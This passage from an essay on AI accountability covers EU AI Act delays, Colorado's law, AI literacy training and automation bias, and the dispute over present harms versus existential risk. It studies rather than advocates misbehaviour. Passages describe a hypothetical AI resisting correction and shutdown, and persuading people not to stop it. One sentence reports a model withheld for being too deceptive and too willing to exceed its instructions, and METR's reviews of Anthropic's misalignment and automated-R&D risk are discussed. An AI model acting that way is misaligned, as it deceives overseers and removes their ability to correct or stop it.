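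The Commission wanted the duties to start once it confirmed that the standards were ready, with a latest possible date. Parliament and the governments replaced this with fixed dates, so companies can plan and late standards won't automatically cause another delay. Lawmakers could still postpone these dates, as they did the original fixed date.

Some critics object mainly to how little the EU did with the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only given itself more time. She is largely right about credit scoring, since a vendor that found Articles 9 to 15 excessive in June will face nearly the same requirements in 2027. Her description is less accurate for machinery makers, who got a different regime, and for the companies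 now under the AI Office.

People who think the Act is too weak could make the same complaint. The amendments did not require outside assessment of credit scores, list a fine for skipping the impact assessment, or create a right to compensation. The exemption for older systems also now covers more of them.

### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most deployers to carry out impact assessments. The legislature delayed its start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments but keeps notices to the people affected, an explanation after an unfavourable decision, and the chance to correct wrong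 data and ask for a human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Colorado gave up most of the preventive duties that the EU has only postponed, but its law gives a refused applicant a review of the decision, which the AI Act does not. Colorado's law would probably help Ana more if her only problem were the record of her debt. It would help her less if the model were unreliable for everyone who has paid off an old debt, because a reviewer who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern.

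## Training for practitioners and the public

A human review helps Ana only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong score. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations that build or use AI to address their staff's AI literacy, whatever the system's level of risk. The EU softened this duty in July 2026, days before national authorities were due to start enforcing it.

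Universities, professional associations and charities also run courses for developers, auditors, officials and the public. Students usually like these courses and often feel more confident afterwards, but there is much less evidence that they behave differently at work.

### Article 4 before and after the amendment

The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI for them, such as contractors. Under the new wording, shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They must still consider what their staff already know, how the system will be used and on whom.

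The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that a strict training duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reports that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 went further and would have replaced the mandatory duty. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the final version an "obligation of means", which requires an effort but not a result.

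The change is smaller than it sounds, because the phrase "to their best extent" already made the duty partly about effort. But an authority could previously have asked whether the clerk who reviews Ana's application knew enough, and the bank can now answer that it offered the clerk a course.

The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers on the original duty, describes the minimum. An organisation should give staff a general understanding of AI, consider whether it builds systems or only uses them, work out what staff need to know about the risks, and design its training accordingly. A company whose employees write advertisements with ChatGPT, for example, should warn them that it can produce false information. Ana's bank would need to teach its clerks more, including what the score predicts and which records it often gets wrong.

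An internal record of the training is enough for the European Commission, which did not require a certificate, a test or an AI officer. However, asking staff only to read a system's instructions may not be sufficient training. The Commission has collected more than 40 examples of training programmes, but copying one does not create a presumption of compliance.

National market surveillance authorities have had the power to enforce Article 4 since August 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July, so they never supervised the earlier, stricter duty. Cabral (2025) points out that the Act's list of fines doesn't mention Article 4. The Commission responds that national laws can set penalties, and that a penalty is more likely if poor training led to an incident. A bank that trains nobody therefore has little risk of a penalty until an incident occurs.

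### What employers have done

Bitkom, a German digital-industry association, asked companies about training before Article 4 applied and again a few months later. The figures come from its *Jedes zweite Unternehmen ermöglicht KI-Fortbildungen* (2024) and *Durchbruch bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025).

| Who can get AI training | November 2024 | September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All staff | 5% | 8% |
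| Most staff | 16% | 21% |
| Selected staff | 28% | 25% |
| Nobody | 48% | 43% |

The law does not seem to have led many more companies to offer training. Training became slightly more common, but the share of companies using AI nearly doubled over about the same period, from 20% to 36%, which could explain the increase by itself. Not all of the 43% are in breach, since a company that uses no AI has nothing to train people for.

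Employees report less training than companies do. In a survey of 550 German workers in early 2026, Bitkom (2026) found that 34% thought their employer offered AI training and 21% had taken it, while 48% used AI at work. Some of these workers have employers too small for the company survey, and others may not have heard about the courses. In Austria, Statistik Austria's *IKT Einsatz in Unternehmen 2025* reports that 83% of companies that use AI let employees take training in it. Nearly all of those companies use informal learning, such as self-study, which may be a well-designed course or a few hours of videos.

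Journal du Net's *Formations IA* (2026), an opinion piece, complains that many French training courses use the threat of an AI Act fine to create urgency. Some employers may be buying these courses to avoid a fine that the Act itself doesn't contain.

### Ethics courses for developers

Computing students traditionally learned ethics in a separate course, if at all. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, which began in 2017, brings philosophers into ordinary computing courses instead. A philosopher typically teaches one class on an ethical problem related to the technical material, such as discrimination in a course on machine learning. This takes little time from a crowded timetable and reaches students who would not otherwise choose an ethics course.

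In surveys after the pilot classes, *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) found that more than 80% of students in every course agreed that the session was interesting. In all but two courses, more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later computing classes. These are good results for a guest lecture, but they measure satisfaction, not whether students can apply what they were taught, such as by finding discrimination in a dataset.

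*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) found that Northeastern University's modules, which last no more than two class periods, increased students' motivation to deal with ethical questions and their expectation of being able to do so. The effect may fade. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies in which Horton and colleagues asked computing students about their interest in ethics and their confidence in handling it. One module raised both scores. Adding more modules in the same semester did not raise confidence further, and both scores fell between semesters until another module raised them again.

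Developers who have already graduated can take fast.ai's *Practical Data Ethics*, a free online course that Rachel Thomas first taught at the University of San Francisco in 2020. Its six lessons cover disinformation, bias, ethical foundations and tools, privacy and surveillance, technology companies' business incentives, and algorithmic colonialism (the export of technology and its harms to poorer countries). The lesson on incentives is unusual and probably useful, because developers who object to a product will usually have to persuade colleagues who are responsible for meeting sales targets.

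### From attitudes to decisions

A better test of ethics teaching is whether it changes decisions. The ACM, the main international association for computing, intends its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

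Participants imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company followed the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it. They told the rest only that the company had strong ethical standards. Each participant then responded to 11 dilemmas, mostly adapted from real ones that developers had posted online. For each dilemma, they chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

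The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions. One dilemma resembled Volkswagen's Dieselgate scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to reduce emissions only when the cars detected an official test.

| | Would build the cheating software | Unsure | Would refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students shown the code | 5 | 1 | 23 |
| Other students | 7 | 3 | 24 |
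| Professionals shown the code | 21 | 1 | 27 |
| Other professionals | 21 | 3 | 32 |

Two-fifths of the professionals were willing to cheat a regulator, whether or not they had just seen a code of ethics. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, because it included so few professionals that a difference of less than about 19 percentage points would not have been statistically significant. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, so it is weak evidence that a whole course would be ineffective.

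The researchers found a more promising effect by accident. None of the 19 students who mentioned Dieselgate afterwards would have built the software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. Perhaps remembering a case in which engineers caused harm works better than reading a principle. But the students weren't randomly assigned to know about Dieselgate, and those who follow such news may already have been more careful.

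Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about how they chose where to apply for jobs. All came from institutions that taught some AI ethics, but most put pay, location and workplace culture ahead of ethical issues. When told that a company they had applied to did something they objected to, many replied that they needed the money (one would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid being homeless) or that no employer was free of ethical problems.

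The study had no comparison group without ethics teaching, so these students might have cared even less without it. The study does show that people can learn to recognise an ethical problem and still accept it for ordinary reasons, which a better syllabus would not remove.

### Certificates for auditors and compliance staff

Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. Even New York's hiring law, which requires auditors to be independent, sets no qualifications for them. Professional associations have started to offer certificates, usually based on standards they set themselves.

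| Credential or standard | Who sets it | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Governance Professional (2024) | IAPP, an association of privacy professionals | An exam on AI law, risk and governance |
| Advanced in AI Audit (2025) | ISACA, an association of IT auditors | An exam for people who already hold an audit qualification |
| ForHumanity Certified Auditor | ForHumanity, a non-profit | Exams on its own audit criteria |
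| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Two international standards bodies | The competence of firms that certify other organisations' management of AI |

An exam can test whether an auditor knows what an impact ratio is and why missing data matter, which some of New York's audits did not show, but not whether the auditor will give a paying client bad news. There seems to be no published comparison of audits by certified and uncertified people, so nobody knows how much certification improves the work.

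Professional associations could also act as a forum, because they can investigate members and withdraw their certificates. Doctors and accountants face similar discipline, but a doctor who loses her licence has to stop practising, while an AI auditor who loses a voluntary certificate can carry on unless clients or the law require one. New York could require a recognised qualification fairly cheaply, but the city would have to decide whose exam was good enough.

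### Teaching officials when to distrust a tool

Following a system's advice without checking it properly is called *over-reliance*, or *automation bias*. It can lead to two kinds of mistake. A clerk might refuse Ana because her score is low, even though her file shows she has paid the debt. Or an official might miss a problem because the software didn't flag it, for example if a tool wrongly set aside a Canadian claimant's file.

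Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people follow wrong advice from automated aids and miss problems the aids don't report, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues explained automation bias to some participants before they used an automated aid. Those participants followed fewer of its wrong instructions but were just as likely to miss problems it hadn't reported. A warning to double-check an aid's advice gives people no particular reason to look for problems when it gives no advice.

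Practice with failures may work better than explanation. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the computer make mistakes during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely. Ana's bank could do the same cheaply by including old cases with known errors in its clerks' training.

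A recent trial with a chatbot is less encouraging. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru (2025) gave Estonian high-school students maths puzzles along with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. A randomly chosen group first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well. The students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions overall, and reading the text did not significantly reduce that share. Those who had read it also ignored more of the correct suggestions than the other students did.

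More distrust is therefore not the same as better judgement. Suppose a bank's scores point to the wrong decision for 10 of every 100 applicants. A clerk who always follows them makes 10 mistakes. If training leads her to catch 5 of those but also to overrule 8 correct scores, she makes

5 + 8 = 13 mistakes

She has become more independent but less accurate. A test of such training has to count how often staff accept a tool's wrong answers and how often they reject its correct ones. Measuring only how often they disagree with the tool would make this course look like a success.

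Longer training does not remove the problem either. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, and gave them six written cases with ChatGPT's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who got sound advice. Every doctor had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. But 20 hours is much more training than most bank clerks will get, and the doctors had more than enough medical knowledge to spot the errors.

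Changing the software or the procedure may reduce reliance on wrong advice more than training people does. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice when the system made them think first, for example by having them decide for themselves before it showed its recommendation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. An employer that judges its training by a satisfaction survey could easily drop the most effective part.

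### Courses for the public

The best-known public course is *Elements of AI*, which the University of Helsinki and Reaktor, a Finnish technology company, launched in 2018. It is free and available in all the EU's official languages, and more than a million people had signed up by 2023. Its six chapters explain what AI is, how search, probability and neural networks work, and how AI may affect society, with exercises that test what people have learned. The course is worth two European university credits, or about 50 hours of study. Germany's publicly funded KI-Campus also offers free courses, including an introduction to the AI Act, and its *EU AI Act* (2026) recommends them to employers.

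*Elements of AI* would teach Ana how a model can pick up errors from old records, but not how to get the bank's data about her, how long the bank has to reply, or which ombudsman takes complaints about loans. For someone who has been refused a loan, a one-page guide and a template for requesting their data would probably be more useful than 50 hours on neural networks.

Some organisations teach people to contest decisions. The *Digital Defense Playbook* (2018), by the American project Our Data Bodies, has workshop exercises in which residents of poor neighbourhoods work out which agencies and companies hold data about them and how that data affects their lives. The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub gives lawyers and campaigners material for challenging software that decides on public benefits. Kevin De Liban, one of the people behind it, represented disabled people in Arkansas after the state used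 an algorithm to cut their home care. A court ordered the state to stop using the algorithm.

Training one lawyer like De Liban may help more people than teaching each affected person about algorithms, because a lawyer can compare clients' cases, as González Pérez did for the Dutch parents. But lawyers can only act for people who come to them, so people still need to know that a decision may have involved software and that they can challenge it. Nobody seems to have tested whether training lawyers or the public leads to more corrected decisions.

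The AI Act's definition of AI literacy includes affected people as well as staff, but Article 4 covers only an organisation's staff and those who operate systems for it. Ana's bank therefore has to support its clerk's AI education but not Ana's.

### Can trained staff make a system accountable?

The case for training is that systems are only as accountable as the people who build, check and run them. A developer who knows about proxies can leave out the postcode, an auditor who understands missing data can refuse to approve a tool, and a clerk who distrusts old debt records can call Ana before refusing her. They can do this before anyone complains and without a regulator.

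Each of these people also needs permission to act. In 2020 Michael Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a checklist for making AI fairer. The practitioners said that individuals pursued fairness work on their own initiative, often against pressure to release products quickly, and they worried that raising concerns would harm their careers. They thought a checklist could give people a legitimate reason to stop and ask questions, but only if it fitted into the way their teams already worked. They also warned that teams might tick the boxes without thinking. The study did not test whether using a checklist made any product fairer.

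Research by Widder and colleagues, which Abdalla and colleagues summarise, also found that engineers with ethical concerns often lacked the power to address them, particularly when the concern was about how a customer would use the technology. The vendor's engineers might know that their loan model is unreliable for people with settled debts, but the bank decides whom to score with it.

Sandra Palmen, a trained employee of the Dutch tax authority, objected in a memo, but nobody passed it to the minister, so more training for her would have achieved nothing. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. That would help an employee whose bank was breaking the Act, but not a clerk who thought a lawful cut-off was unfair.

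Clerks also need enough time to check the model's score. A clerk who has to decide 60 applications in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If checking an old debt takes half an hour, she can check very few, however well she understands the model. Most clerks in this position would learn to accept the score, even at a bank with an excellent training record.

Defenders of training can reply that authority is useless to people who don't know how to use it. British police investigators had the power to make further enquiries after a face match, but some did not know that they needed to. New York's enforcement staff had the power to act against employers but missed most of the potential violations that the state's auditors found. Lack of expertise only partly explains this, because the staff had not used the help available to them.

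The reply is right, and it applies to nearly every mechanism that relies on human judgement. It supports training people for a particular task, such as reading a face match or checking a debt record, more than giving them a general course on AI. It doesn't justify counting completed courses as evidence of accountability. Ana's bank could produce better evidence by measuring how often its clerks catch planted errors, how often they wrongly overrule good scores, and what happens to the cases they refer upwards.

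In the Bitkom survey of workers, 62% named uncertainty about who is responsible for mistakes as a drawback of AI at work, more than named any other drawback. Training can tell workers who is responsible only if their employer has decided. The AI Act's separate duty to give overseers authority starts in December 2027. Until then, a bank can comply with Article 4 by teaching a clerk to recognise a wrong score, even if she has no power to change it.

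## Present harms and existential risk: the dispute since 2023

Most of the cases so far concern systems that banks, employers or officials were already using on people. Some researchers and campaigners worry more about *existential risk*, the risk that AI will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They want to hold AI companies accountable for models that have not harmed anyone yet, even models that nobody has built. Since 2023 they have argued with researchers who study present harms about which risks are worse, and about whether attention to one reduces attention to the other.

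### The letter and the reply

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They feared the development of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Elon Musk were among the first of almost 32,000 people to sign, but the leading laboratories carried on training.

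Much of the letter reflected concerns shared by people who study present harms. Its signatories asked for independent experts to audit the laboratories' safety rules, and for new regulators, a certification system, labels on synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI. The first source in its notes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the 2021 paper that had led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. The paper describes language models as systems that string together likely words without understanding them, and warns about the biases they pick up from their training data.

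Its four listed authors, Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, did not welcome the citation. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they agreed with a few of the recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that describing software as a powerful mind makes people trust it too much and hides who is responsible for it. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and a say for the people AI already affects, including migrants under surveillance at borders, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering models' outputs.

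Gebru and colleagues were unfair in one respect when they replied that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which they said included synthetic media and the concentration of power. The signatories had asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda, and had objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

The reply was right about the letter's main request, though. Pausing work on models more powerful than GPT-4 would not have affected a hiring tool, a police face search or the score that Ana's bank gave her, because those systems are far smaller. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also complained that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4" and called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

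### The argument for putting present harms first

The argument behind the reply has three premises:

1. AI systems already harm identifiable people.
2. Courts, regulators and the public can make the companies behind those systems answer for the harm.
3. Talk of extinction draws attention and power away from that work.

It follows that governments and researchers should concentrate on present harms.

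Few people deny that AI systems harm people now, but it is often hard to establish who was harmed by what. Many of the applicants suing Workday cannot tell whether its AI ever scored them. In the Dutch benefits scandal, a repayment rule caused most of the financial damage, not the risk model. Someone who looks only for harm done by AI may therefore miss an official or a rule that did more harm. Gebru and colleagues can accept this, since they blame companies rather than software.

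It is much less certain that anyone can hold the companies accountable. New York City does not appear to have fined any employer under its hiring law, and Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday has gone nearly four years without a ruling on whether the company discriminated. If forums struggle to get an explanation from a software vendor, present harms may be harder to address than the argument assumes. But these failures are mostly reasons to give the forums more power. They are also a problem for anyone who hopes the same governments will restrain the largest AI companies.

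The premise that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms has caused the most argument. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from newspaper articles and interviews. In their version, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems.

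Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction is responsible for investment in AI, executives' dominance of debates about regulation, or lawmakers' neglect of present harms. They consider ChatGPT's success a simpler explanation for the investment. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated debates about regulating their products, usually by playing the risks down. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues do accept that some choices involve a trade-off. Money spent on removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent extinction.

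Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, so the assessment is not neutral. The Californian example is also out of date, because Newsom signed a narrower law on frontier models a year later. But the assessment is right about its main point, which is that two things can become more prominent together without one causing the other.

### Testing the distraction argument

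Hoes and Gilardi ran the most direct test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, which was existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would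 be.

If the distraction argument were right about public opinion, people who had just read about extinction would have worried less about bias, misinformation and job losses. The table compares them with the control group. The adjusted *p*-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, after allowing for the number of comparisons.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Difference | Adjusted *p* |
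| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
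| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. If anything, some of that concern rose. The exception, a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment, so it was probably due to chance. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

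This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post that discusses the experiments, goes further and argues that people who worry about one danger from AI generally worry more about the others.

However, the participants gave their ratings straight after reading a few headlines, so the experiments can't show the effects of years of such coverage. Rating scales also let someone give both extinction and bias nine out of ten, whereas a foundation with one grant to award has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

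There is some evidence that institutions do make this choice. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, when the government was preoccupied with catastrophic risk. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not work on bias. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules on credit scoring and hiring software but not its rules for general-purpose models, which cover catastrophic risks.

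But neither decision is clear evidence of distraction. The British government also wanted to promote economic growth and national security, and EU lawmakers were responding to late technical standards and complaints about cost. None of the failures in the earlier cases seems to have happened because officials were preoccupied with extinction. New York's enforcement staff lacked money and expertise, and the Dutch tax authority was reclaiming whole allowances before most politicians had heard of existential risk from AI. The distraction argument is probably wrong about the public and remains unproven for governments. A proper test would track budgets, staff and hearing time over several years.

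### The argument for acting before the harm

The other side's argument also has three premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause extinction or some other harm that nobody can undo.
2. Holding a company to account afterwards would come too late to repair such harm, and the prospect of it would not reliably prevent it.
3. People may not get another chance to intervene once AI systems are powerful enough.

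It follows that someone must be able to stop a developer before the harm occurs.

Swoboda and colleagues describe two ways AI could cause extinction. In one, people misuse it, for example to design a pathogen. In the other, a system pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so the system might resist correction. It might also help build more capable successors until people could no longer control them.

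Critics object that each step is uncertain and that the probabilities are guesses. A survey of machine-learning researchers, cited by Hoes and Gilardi, found a median estimate of 5% for the probability of outcomes as bad as extinction if AI reaches human-level intelligence. That figure summarises opinions, and there are no past cases to check it against. If a large enough harm justified action at any probability, a campaigner could always win the argument by imagining a worse harm.

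*Big bang, low bar*, a response to a *Nature* editorial against talk of "AI doomsday", argues that the worse a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. This seems right as a reason to investigate a risk, but it can't determine how much to spend on it. Existential risk from AI is also less speculative than it was in 2023, now that OpenAI has cancelled a release because the model was too deceptive and too willing to exceed its instructions.

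The premise about timing conflicts with Bovens's definition, in which an actor explains its conduct after the fact. After an extinction there would be no forum. Even for a smaller catastrophe, liability gives companies too little reason to be careful, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and removes a 0.1% chance of $10 trillion in damage. It prevents $10 billion of expected harm, so it is clearly worth taking. But if the company could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected saving is only

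0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million

It would save money by skipping the precaution.

The best objection is that present harms can also be irreversible. The Deceuninck family cannot get back the years their daughters spent in foster care, and the states suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT coached people to kill themselves. People who study present harms also want checks before release, which impact assessments and the EU's conformity assessments are meant to provide. The premise therefore supports prevention in general, not a special concern with extinction. Prevention also carries a risk, because whoever can stop a developer has to act on a forecast, and an error could deprive people of something useful.

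Some critics have replied confidently to the premise that there may be no later chance to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice on a malevolent doomsday computer was "don't build one". Others have argued that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips, or that people would notice the danger and turn the machines off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a system much better than people at planning and persuasion could find its own resources and persuade people not to stop it.

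That answer assumes a very capable system, which is part of what the critics doubt. But it shows that the safest time to intervene is before anyone builds such a system. So Pinker's advice and the request for a pause are similar in that both rely on people deciding not to build something. They differ mainly over whether competing companies will make that decision unprompted.

### Positions between the camps

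Several researchers reject the choice between addressing present harms and addressing existential risk. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed almost 400 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed. They found much work on practical problems in current systems, such as inputs designed to fool a model. They worry that equating safety with preventing extinction drives away researchers who could contribute, and makes people who doubt forecasts of extinction resist useful safety measures. Their sample may understate the interest in extinction, since many who study it publish on company websites and forums. The review still shows that people can work on AI safety without taking a position on extinction.

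Kasirzadeh has also questioned the assumption that an existential catastrophe would be a single event. In a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, she distinguishes a *decisive* risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an *accumulative* one. In the accumulative case, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) had made the related argument that present-day AI could worsen existential risks from other sources. The Future of Life Institute cited that paper in the notes to its letter.

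If Kasirzadeh is right, holding companies to account for present harms also reduces existential risk. But it is difficult to hold anyone responsible for harm that accumulates. A court can ask whether one vendor's score discriminated, but not which of a thousand companies weakened public trust. This is Bovens's problem of many hands on a much larger scale. The theory is also hard to test, because almost any harm could count as a contribution to a later collapse.

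Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a more sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly, because organisations take decades to adapt to a new technology however quickly it improves. That leaves time for ordinary regulation. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies because that would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' safeguards. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks.

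Their distinction between inventing and adopting AI is useful, and most cases in which people seek redress today involve fairly simple software. The distinction is less useful for AI companies, whose researchers can adopt a new model as soon as it works, without waiting for customers or regulators, and use it to develop the next one.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the debate over utopia and extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms properly describes what AI may do to poorer countries. It also notes that Britain's House of Lords called fears about human survival exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though the House did not rule out catastrophe.

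The two sides also have a practical reason to cooperate. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy groups, find that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. People become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners who want limits on frontier AI may therefore need support from voters who worry about present harms.

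The methods of the two sides can also be combined. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that safety tests focus too much on models and too little on the products built around them. In their example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." One component retrieves messages about late nights at work, another classifies the remark as a mental health crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report on a passing complaint. Every component may have worked as its maker intended. Testing the language model alone would not reveal the problem, just as auditing the model that scored Ana would not reveal that her bank ignored complaints.

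### Both concerns before the New York City Council

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council, which had passed the law on auditing hiring tools, held its first citywide hearing on AI. The Chief reports that union leaders and workers' advocates testified alongside technology companies and former employees of AI laboratories. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, thought it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs". Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, warned that AI with the wrong goals could be a greater threat than China's rapid progress.

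The hearing gave both concerns a public audience, but the council can do far more about present harms. It can change its hiring law and question the officials who enforce it. It has little power over how companies in California train their models. Coxon's warning could embarrass those companies in New York, but any action on it would have to come from a state or national government.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

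The most informative attempt to hold a company to account for a future risk came from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR takes no payment from AI companies for this work, though they give it access to their models. In 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's account of the risk that AI will automate AI research. If models speed up the development of their successors, progress could become too fast for anyone inside or outside the company to check.

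In the first review, METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of staff had too few participants and badly framed questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) then examined part of the August report for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing.

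METR had much more direct access to evidence for its next assessment. Between mid-August and late October, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, data on training and interviews with staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and thought the most likely explanation was that AI was helping with the work. It found no bottleneck holding progress back.

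The estimate is rough. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate also covers tasks that a computer can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower. But one researcher described a plausible mechanism, saying that with AI's help people now try many more of the experiments they used to skip because setup took a day or two.

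METR also compared these findings with Anthropic's public statements. In August the company had written that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

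In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

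Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could worsen the risk under review. But a company that only wanted to protect its business would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and that the details were commercially sensitive.

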